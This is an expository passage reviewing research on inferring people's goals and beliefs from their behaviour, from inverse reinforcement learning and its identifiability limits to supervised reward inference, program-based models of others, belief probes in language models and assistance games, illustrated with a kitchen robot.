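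The robot in the kitchen could recover because it had only two hypotheses about what Ana wanted and a fixed rule for how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the case where the rule is also unknown. They suppose that the learner already knows the person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible state, so watching her for longer or in more situations would add nothing. The learner has to split this policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π.

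Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Because this planner is compatible with every R, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever a machine acting for this person does, its loss would therefore be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

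Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out implausible theories of a person, such as one in which her planner ignores what she wants. Scientists rely on this preference when they draw a smooth curve through a set of points, although infinitely many other curves would also fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows.

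1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits. Applying p to R produces π, and this step needs very little extra code.
2. From π, a few more lines of code produce pairs that fit but are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner always outputs π. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, so all she wants is to do exactly what she does. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst action available.
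3. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all, and a preference for simplicity cannot rule it out.

A similar trick produces the opposite of the right answer. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) describes Ana correctly, the pair (−p, −R) fits her behavior just as well and adds only a couple of minus signs. That pair describes the person Filan and Shah discussed, who has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible.

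Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the truth about a real person is considerably more complex than the absurd pairs. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result they do prove depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, so the proof assumes a reasonable language, in which operations such as negation are short. Simplicity still fails to identify the true pair if it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

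People often agree about what someone wants and when she is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

In their own example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one possible hand would beat hers. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the round. Perhaps she wants to win the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold that hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has decided from his manner that he does hold it. These goals are opposites, but each explains the call when paired with the right belief. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could settle the matter by reading whether the code estimated Bob's hand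 from the cards or from his behaviour, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested. An observer can't read a human brain this way, because it has no variable names.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A learner can get around the theorem by considering only some planners. Evans and colleagues, who built the model of the closed noodle shop, gave each taste, belief and bias within a limited range the same prior probability. None of their agents tries to do badly, so the learner never considers the reversed version of a person. That restriction is a normative assumption, although a mild one.

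The agents in the model may be impatient in a way that makes them change their minds. A reward that is *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* sets how impatient the agent is. Such an agent may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but then take the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day arrives. Only some agents foresee this change and plan around it.

In one test, an agent went out to eat three times and chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the café trip it took a long way round, as if to avoid walking past the doughnuts. A model that left out impatience inferred that the agent liked doughnuts better and treated the café trip as noise. The full model, which included impatience, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed, which is too close to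 an even split to be much evidence either way.

Another experiment provides better evidence that people consider beliefs. Participants saw a single route and wrote their own explanations for it, without knowing what the agent knew. One wrote that the agent "did not know there was a closer location". Participants cited preferences or false beliefs more often than temptation, and the model's top three explanations matched theirs. Like the food-truck study, this experiment shows that the model agrees with human observers, but Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

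Inferring a person's beliefs and desires together often leaves several possible explanations for her behavior, but a robot that keeps track of them all can at least identify what would be useful to find out.

### How much does a wrong model cost?

No list of biases will describe a real person exactly, so it matters how badly an inaccurate behaviour model distorts the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. Each simulated person planned ahead in the standard way, but with one part of the calculation altered. Some were short-sighted, and others had false beliefs about how the world works. For instance, people with an illusion of control treated likely outcomes as more certain than they were, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

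When the robot treated these people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The simulations of short-sighted people show why. Such a person may walk to a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to notice a large one further off. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that the large reward means little to her.

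However, the robot did not need a perfect model. A robot that assumed the right type of bias often did better than one that assumed random noise, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong. Similarly, the robot doesn't need the exact value of *q* to name the right drink when Ana wants coffee, because any value above 0.5 will do.

Chan and colleagues also found that a robot can learn more about what someone wants from a biased person than from a rational one, if it has an accurate model of the bias. In a driving simulation, the robot had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward function, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged normally,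 so watching them roughly halved the number of possibilities.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied smaller errors in the behaviour model. They first warned that when a person has a continuous range of actions, a model can be as close as you like to her real behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

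Suppose someone picks numbers between 0 and 1 and prefers low ones, but also has a strange attraction to a tiny interval around 0.9. She rarely picks a number in that interval because it is so narrow, so a model of her choices that omits it is almost perfect. But if a learner using that model has recorded only one pick, and that pick was 0.9, it will conclude that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's oddity has to fall exactly where the data are.

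They then prove a more encouraging result. Let θ\* stand for the parameters of the true reward function and θ̃ for those the learner infers. Let π\* be the person's real policy and π̃ the learner's model of it. Under one condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) · E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as they come apart. The constant *c* is larger when the probabilities of her actions depend more sharply on the reward. The inequality means that halving the error in the behaviour model halves the largest error the learner should expect in the reward. The condition is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation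 problems that break this condition, but the biases they tested gave results in line with the bound.

One of those biases is a false belief about what one's actions will do. If Δ is the largest gap between what the person expects and what the learner assumes she expects, the error in the behaviour model is at most proportional to Δ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weak for people who plan far ahead, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

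Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from their play. Its estimates improved as the researchers moved its behaviour model from near-perfect play towards how the ten people played.

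This helps designers who already have a roughly accurate behaviour model. It does little for the robot that assumes Ana saw the swap, because that robot assigns a probability of only 0.12 to something she does 88 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct behaviour model would single out one reward function, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

### Evidence that can separate beliefs from desires

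Rawat and Rust give the example of a world with ten states and two actions. A complete record of someone's behaviour there provides ten independent numbers, one for each state. By their count, it takes 211 numbers to specify her reward function, her beliefs about what each action leads to and her discount factor. Her behaviour alone can't determine all of these, so the researcher has to supply the rest.

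One solution is to study people whose goals are already known. Professional tennis players want to win, so economists assigned a reward of 1 to winning a game and 0 to losing it. With some reasonable restrictions on what players might believe, they inferred from the direction of each serve how players thought that direction affected their chances. They concluded that players served less well than they could have because those beliefs were distorted. A robot might do the same with Ana on a morning when she has said that she wants coffee, or train on many people whose goals it already knows. It could then use what it learned about how people act on their beliefs to help infer a goal it doesn't know.

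Economists more often fix the beliefs and infer the rewards, usually by assuming rational expectations. Even then, different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R(s, a) with:

R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)·*h*(s′) − *h*(s)

This is like paying someone when she enters each state and charging her when she leaves it. The payments cancel along any route, except for an amount that depends only on where she started, so her choices do not change. But if the learner uses this altered reward in a world with different transition probabilities, the payments no longer cancel and its predictions can be wrong. Rawat and Rust mention a simulated four-legged robot that failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs, because what it had learned mixed the goal with the way its old body moved. When researchers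 used a method designed to keep the two separate, the robot learned to crawl.

Researchers can remove this ambiguity by assuming that they know the value of one action in every state. If they are wrong about that value, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards will be false. They can also observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments, which determines the reward function up to a constant. For Ana, a useful second environment would be a kitchen with glass cupboard doors, where she could not be wrong about what was inside.

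This seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that more environments need not help, but the two claims concern learners that start with different information. Extra environments help a learner that starts with a correct model of how the person turns rewards into choices and what she expects her actions to do, but not one that starts with no assumptions about how she plans. A robot that uses the glass doors to find out what Ana wants relies on the assumption that she looks through the glass and acts on what she sees.

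A learner can also estimate a person's rewards and beliefs together, with a prior that her beliefs are fairly accurate. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each combination by the average of

log π(a | s) + λ·log P(s′ | s, a)

over the recorded steps. The first term rewards a combination for predicting what the person did. The second rewards it if the beliefs it attributes to her, written P, would have predicted what happened next. The weight λ expresses how accurate the learner expects her beliefs to be.

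They tried this on a simulated agent that travelled to the top right corner of a 25-square grid. The learner put 95 per cent of the estimated goal on that corner and the three squares around it when λ was 0.5, but only 51 per cent when λ was 0.001. At the lower weight, it also inferred that the agent believed it could move diagonally towards the corner, which the grid did not allow. With beliefs nearly free to vary, the learner could explain the agent's route by wishful thinking as well as by its goal.

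The agent in this test understood the grid correctly, so a high λ was bound to help. In Ana's kitchen, a very high λ would push the robot back towards assuming she knew about the swap. Wei and colleagues leave open which priors would suit people who are biased or mistaken. A sensible prior for the robot would depend on the circumstances, since Ana is likely to have accurate beliefs about an open shelf but less likely to have them about a cupboard that someone rearranged while she was out.

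If the evidence still fits several reward functions, the machine can keep all of them and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes this as a general method. Suppose that bringing Ana the wrong drink would make her worse off by 2 units, while bringing both drinks would make her worse off by 0.5 because of the clutter. The robot should then bring both, since that limits her loss to 0.5. The method also gives the size of this worst-case loss, so a designer can tell when the evidence is too poor to act on.

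But a person's behaviour narrows the set of possible reward functions only if the designer assumes something about how she acts. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, the designer assumes, for example, that she acts optimally, or within a stated distance of it. Without some such assumption, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the set would include every reward function, and every action would be terrible under at least one of them.

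### Assuming a belief without representing it

All these methods assume something about what the person believes or how she acts on it, but not all of them represent her beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a family of model-free methods that learn rewards directly from records of states, actions and next states, without estimating transition probabilities. These methods contain no variable for what the person expected. Yet Rawat and Rust point out that the methods are correct only if people have rational expectations, because they treat what happened next as what the person thought would happen.

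One of their examples is a study of people reading serial fiction online, who decide after each episode whether to read the next. That decision depends on what a reader expects from the next episode, and those expectations seem hard to write down. The researchers used the text of the episodes and the readers' recorded choices, and gave stopping a value of zero. If readers regularly expected better episodes than they got, the method would count some of their hope as enjoyment. Training a reward model on people's ratings of an AI system's answers can involve a similar hidden assumption, that the raters understood what they were rating.

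A fixed assumption about what Ana believes is enough when the shelf is open and she can see everything. It would also be enough if she always missed the swaps, because a robot with *q* fixed at 1 in its code would do as well as one that tracked her beliefs.

But suppose she sees half of the swaps and misses the rest. The only accurate fixed value of *q* is then 0.5, at which the robot learns nothing from her reach about which drink she wants. A robot that notes whether she was in the room can set *q* to 0 on some mornings and 1 on others, and it will always assign a probability of 0.88 to the drink she thinks she is reaching for. A minimal theory of mind, which records where she last saw each drink, would be enough.

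## Can a learned system do without explicit belief and desire variables?

An engineer could program the robot to record where Ana last saw each drink. A neural network might also learn to track something equivalent if it trained on enough kitchens where someone had labelled what each person wanted. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind in *Supervised Reward Inference*. The method has no variable for what a person believes, and it does not assume that people act sensibly.

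### From behaviour straight to reward

The training data for Supervised Reward Inference (SRI) cover many tasks. For each task, the learner gets some recordings of behaviour, *T*, and a sample of states with their true rewards. One network, *f*, condenses the recordings into a list of numbers that stands for the task. A second network, *g*, takes that list and a state *s* and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average squared error:

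E[(g(s, f(T)) − R(s))²]

After training, the learner can watch someone do a new task and predict the reward of any state. A planning or reinforcement learning program then finds actions that maximize that predicted reward.

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean. This is the average of R(s) over everything the person might want, weighted by each possibility's probability given the recordings. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI approaches this average as the number of training tasks grows, assuming that the networks can represent the posterior mean, that training finds the best settings, and that the labelled states cover the whole environment. A policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest expected return under the remaining uncertainty. They therefore call the method asymptotically Bayes-optimal, meaning that with enough training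 data, no other method could do better on average from the same recordings.

The network can do without a belief variable, but it still needs the evidence from which one could infer a belief. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that coffee or tea is worth 2 to each person in the training kitchens and the other drink is worth 0. Half of these people were out of the room and missed the swap. If the recordings show who was out, the network should learn to predict 1.76 for coffee and 0.24 for tea when someone who was out opens the left cupboard, the same values that a robot with a belief variable would calculate. But if the camera switches on only when the person reaches, so the recordings don't show who was out, the network will predict 1 for each drink, however many kitchens it trains on.

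Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to reach a target, or pick up an object and place it at the target. Most experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. Many demonstrations were deliberately bad. In some, the arm moved randomly most of the time, and in others it headed for a point well away from the target.

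In one experiment, the demonstrator gestured towards the target without touching the object. The robot learned to move the object 82 per cent of the way to the target on average, compared with 90 per cent when it trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods made no progress. SRI also learned to correct almost perfectly for consistent errors, such as always reaching for the mirror image of the target. Random errors did more damage because they destroyed information about where the target was. Such a network should therefore learn fairly easily to correct for a false belief that misleads people consistently.

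The method can need a lot of labelled data. When the demonstrators circled the wrong point in the pick-and-place task, the robot moved the object 78 per cent of the way with the full training set. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, it moved the object 2 per cent of the way. If the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot learned to seek them out.

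### Learning people's biases first

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate how simulated people turn rewards into actions, then used that network to infer rewards from actions. The simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how reliably their moves would work.

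The researchers first trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards. For each of 1,000 new grids, they then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network reproduced the person's behaviour. The score was the share of the available reward that a robot would collect if it planned with the inferred reward function. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, the score was 90 per cent. It was 80 per cent when the network had learned from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann rule, and 67 per cent when it had learned from ones who always chose optimally.

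However, the network was only an approximate planner, and its planning errors hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning program scored 98 per cent and the learned planner 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases, at least until such networks planned better.

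Schwarzer and colleagues later ran a version of SRI on the same grids. It mapped each person's behaviour directly to a reward function, without a planner. With 5,000 training examples, it came close to the maximum score for every kind of person and matched or beat the learned planner every time. They suspect that SRI did better because it did not have to learn to plan first. In this setting, then, an explicit model of how people choose did not help and sometimes lowered the score.

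One limit on applying this result to real people is that somebody must already know what people want in the training tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues could read the rewards from the simulator. In a kitchen, researchers could ask people which drink they want, but people may be unable to say what they want from a career or a friendship. Schwarzer and colleagues describe as an open problem how to learn from estimated rewards, such as estimates based on people's stated preferences or facial expressions.

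The other condition is that behaviour in use must come from the same distribution as behaviour in training. Suppose all the training kitchens had solid cupboard doors and Ana's has glass ones. She was out during the swap, but now she can see the tea, and she opens the left cupboard because she wants it. The network has learned that people who were out and reach left usually want coffee, so it still predicts 1.76 for coffee. A robot with a belief variable could infer that she wants tea if it had a rule that people can see through glass.

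### Predicting people with short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, leave out rewards as well as beliefs. Their system, ROTE, looks for everyday scripts of the kind that let a driver predict a pedestrian at a crossing without knowing where she is going. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a record of what someone observed and did, and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it.
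2. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other actions, so one slip does not rule a program out.
3. ROTE uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each program is given the record. It can also replace unlikely programs with new ones.
4. The most probable programs predict the next action, and ROTE weights each prediction by the program's probability.

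A program for Ana might have her open the left cupboard at seven and, if there is no coffee in it, open the right one. This program needs no variable for her belief, but its check for coffee works much like a desire. The language model could also write a program that stores where she last saw the coffee. ROTE therefore allows for beliefs and desires but does not require them.

The researchers compared ROTE with a network trained to copy behaviour, a language model that predicted the next action directly, and AutoToM, the system described earlier that decides which mental states to model. In a grid world where agents moved coloured blocks, ROTE was the most accurate at predicting agents that followed ten handwritten scripts. Across the study, it outperformed the other methods by as much as 50 per cent. After observing an agent for 20 steps in one grid, it also predicted the agent's next ten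 actions in another grid better than the other methods did.

For the human study, ten people acted out their own interpretations of the ten scripts. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next action about as accurately as these observers. ROTE was better on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, but the observers were much better when the person had a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner, and goal-directed behaviour is what a value learner most needs to understand.

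The design also favoured ROTE, because the people were acting out scripts. The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against modelling mental states, because AutoToM ran on much smaller language models here than in its own tests. ROTE also did best in a household simulator, where it predicted which of 19 tools an AI agent would use next. But its accuracy there fell when the researchers restricted its programs to a rigid script format, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

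Jha and colleagues say that ROTE predicts only actions, not beliefs or goals. They add that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, as some philosophers hold, finding the right program could amount to inferring the belief.

### Does a good prediction reveal what someone wants?

Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any examples in which the rewards were known. The planner started by imitating an optimal person in one version and from scratch in another. The table shows how well each version predicted an optimal person's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. It also shows how much of the available reward a robot could collect using the rewards each version inferred.

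| Method | Moves predicted | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned together from scratch | 72% | 3% |
| Learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 64% | 89% |
| Exact planning program | 26% | 98% |

The version that best predicted the person's moves learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. This is a practical case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, in which a wrong planner and a wrong reward function can together produce the right moves. Shah and colleagues note that a method can also find the right goal and still predict the wrong move, because several moves are often equally good.

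An observer who knows what someone wants may still be unable to predict her choices in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent that acts on a causal model of its world and chooses whatever it expects to be best. Their paper is about AI systems, but the argument also applies to a person who meets the same description.

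In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make the same predictions for the period before the change. Under one, B would now work for 80 per cent of patients and A for 20 per cent. Under the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The agent's next choice depends on which model it holds, and an observer cannot tell which from its earlier behaviour.

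Past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new conditions were already common in the observer's data. Data from several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the observer knows that something has changed but not how, she cannot rule out any choice.

Ana may drink coffee every morning because she likes the taste or because she believes the caffeine helps her concentrate. A script in which she makes coffee at seven fits both explanations. If the shop has only decaf, she will probably want it in the first case but not in the second. To decide what to buy, a robot needs to know what she thinks coffee does for her, or to ask her.

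### Beliefs inside language models

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports the experiment described earlier, in which probes could read a story character's beliefs from Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes tested for the character's view of events and for that of an "oracle" who knew everything in the story. The models generally represented the oracle's view more clearly. Probes that were small neural networks were more accurate than linear ones.

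A more powerful probe also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a model's activations record when Ana left the room and when the swap took place, but the model never compares the two times. A flexible probe could learn to compare them and output that she thinks the coffee is on the left, even though the model never computed her belief.

The researchers in that experiment also intervened on the network, which avoids this problem because it tests what the model does instead of relying on the probe's answer. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* describes a similar procedure for models that also take in images. It trains a separate probe on each attention head, a component that passes information between parts of the input, and uses the most accurate probes to choose where to intervene. But an intervention can change more than a belief. It might make a model more willing to give any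 answer that contradicts the facts.

The representations were also fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the oracle's view stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the prompts, but the character's view changed even when the new wording should have made no difference. A value learner needs the character's view most when it differs from the facts. If the model keeps only the facts, it will make the same mistake as the robot that assumes Ana saw the swap.

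Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B are very small by current standards, and leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests. However, the same overview reports that small changes to a test's format can still make the leading models perform worse. It also distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting someone's mental state in words) from functional theory of mind (acting in line with that prediction). A model may correctly predict that Ana thinks the coffee is on the left, then hand her the tea when someone asks it to help. Researchers who want to use such a model for value learning therefore need to test its actions as well as its stated predictions.

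### Does every capable agent need a model of the world?

Experiments on particular networks cannot show whether all capable systems need such representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that is relevant here. They consider an agent that can see the complete state of its environment and pursue any goal made up of at most *n* steps. At each goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They show that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

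√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method makes the agent choose between two outcomes. Suppose the robot can offer Ana coffee many times, and its first action commits it to the goal that she accepts more than *k* times or the goal that she accepts *k* times or fewer. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is low and "*k* or fewer" when *k* is high. The value of *k* at which it switches gives a rough estimate of how often it acts as if she accepts. If the true probability that she accepts is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 100, the estimate will be within about 0.075 of the truth.

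The theorem holds however the agent was built or trained, so an agent this capable must have learned how its environment works, even if it has no explicit world model. Agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action are an exception and need no world model. Richens and colleagues emphasise that the theorem does not show how the agent uses what it has learned.

Applying this to other people's minds requires further assumptions. The theorem assumes that the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Ana may reach left one morning and right another, depending on what she has seen, even when the contents of the cupboards are the same. The state must therefore include her belief, or the events that produced it, as well as the contents. If it includes her belief, the robot cannot see the complete state, and the original theorem does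 not apply.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything and that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half and the goals to refer to the hidden states. Getting Ana what she wants is a goal of this kind, but making her smile might not be. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes also points out that an agent may achieve a goal about hidden states without being able to tell that it has, which would make this competence hard to train or test.

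Rare events are another difficulty. Suppose Ana has a false belief about the cupboards on one morning in 200 (a probability of 0.005). With the same *n* and δ as before, the theorem allows an error of about 0.011, so a robot that acted as if she never had false beliefs could still be within the limit. Even perfect transition probabilities would predict what Ana does without showing how much of it comes from her beliefs and how much from her desires.

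### What explicit variables are still good for

Some networks, such as ToMnet (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018), learn from the behaviour of many different agents to predict the behaviour of new agents. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) object in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that such a network may mix an agent's beliefs and desires in its internal activity, so nobody can change one without changing the other.

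One study tested a network with separate variables for beliefs and desires on simulated pedestrians. There were 24 possible destinations, and each pedestrian preferred some of them and might wrongly believe that up to five were closed. The network estimated a pedestrian's desires from ten earlier walks, and used these together with five recent walks to estimate her beliefs. It then predicted her destination from the two estimates and her current walk. A comparison network learned from the same labels for beliefs and desires but did not have to base its prediction on those estimates.

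The researchers tested both networks on combinations of false beliefs that had not appeared in training. By the end of a walk, the network with separate variables identified the right destination 52 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the other network. But in a separate test on combinations seen in training, removing the belief variable changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, much less than removing the desire variable did.

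Doering and colleagues then changed the variables by hand, halfway through a walk. When they replaced a pedestrian's desires with a desire for another type of destination, the predicted probability of that type rose by 14 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on how they made the change. When they changed the belief variable to indicate that the pedestrian believed her destination was closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only about 2 points. It should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed. The rest of the network hardly used the variable labelled as belief.

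If a robot using a Bayesian model believes that Ana missed the swap and she corrects it by saying, "I saw you move it," the robot can change *q* from 1 to 0. This lowers the probability that she wanted coffee from 0.88 to 0.12. An SRI network could respond in the same way only if it took her remark as an input and had learned from enough similar remarks.

An explicit variable also lets an engineer see why the robot brought coffee, although the variable's value may be wrong. Doering and colleagues' network, for example, was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian thought were closed. ROTE's programs are also easy to inspect, so a system can be understandable without describing people in terms of beliefs and desires.

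Separate variables are most useful when only some of what the system has learned still applies. Schwarzer and colleagues tried a version of SRI that predicted the best actions instead of the rewards. It often did as well as the reward-predicting version or better, especially with little training data. But if the environment starts to respond differently, the learned actions may be useless, while a learned reward function can still be used to train a new policy. Similarly, if Ana's cupboards get glass doors, what the robot has learned about her taste in drinks remains useful, but it has to change its assumptions about what she can see. An SRI network doesn't store those assumptions separately, so it would need new training examples.

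Those examples need labels only for what people want, whereas Doering and colleagues also needed labels for what people believe. A simulator can supply both, but records of real people's movements don't include their beliefs. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as whether people change their route only after someone announces a closure. For a robot that will only work in kitchens like the ones it trained in, a separate belief variable may not be worth that effort.

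## Can a machine help someone without inferring her goal?

Most of the learners described so far only watch. An assistant in Ana's kitchen also acts, so it can affect what she shows it and may be able to help before it knows what she wants. One design makes learning her goal part of a joint task. Another tries to give her more influence over what happens, without inferring her goal.

### The assistance game

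*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using ordinary IRL to build an assistant. A robot that adopted Ana's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that she acts as if she were alone, so it doesn't account for her teaching the robot. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach it, and she might do better to stop and show it where the spare coffee is.

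Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. At each step both players see the state *s* of the world, choose actions, and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior probability for each possible value of θ and has to learn more from what she does.

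Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching the robot her preferences. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she were acting alone, she would have a reason to do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

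Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a teacher steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned more when the teacher chose a route to inform it than when she chose the most rewarding route. In their illustrated example, the teacher seeking the most reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher trying to inform the robot visited both valuable areas.

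The game is interactive, because each player's best action depends on how the other will respond, but it is also fully representational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's probability distribution over θ, so the robot needs no other record of past play. Because θ is fixed before play begins, the interaction can reveal what Ana wants but cannot create or change it, whereas De Jaegher and Di Paolo think real interactions often do.

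The game represents the human's desires, but she can't be wrong about the state of the world because she sees the same state as the robot. A robot using this model would interpret Ana's reach for the left cupboard as choosing tea, and might even infer that she was teaching it that she likes tea. A designer could add the human's beliefs as another hidden variable, but the proof would then no longer apply as it stands, because it assumes θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not.

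The optimal strategies also assume that the players have agreed on them in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the human's half. These strategies are hard to compute, too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning over everything the robot might come to believe is still too slow to do while the robot works. It gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for repeated games, with a guarantee tied to about 63 per cent of the reward the best joint strategy would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised solution.

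### Building a house from an unseen blueprint

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the block-building game Minecraft to create one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house they are building. The pair gains a point when either player places or removes a block correctly, and loses one for a mistake.

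The assistant's neural network takes in the history of play and proposes actions, estimates how many points are still to come, predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and predicts what the human will do next. A search program uses these outputs to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. The block predictions form a blueprint, which is an explicit variable for what the human wants. The network has no variable for what she believes, but it hardly needs one because she can see both the actual blueprint and the blocks.

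Predicting the goal separately seems to have mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns actions directly from the points it earns. Its best version built 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero. The researchers suggest that PPO did badly because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so extra computation during play does not explain its advantage.

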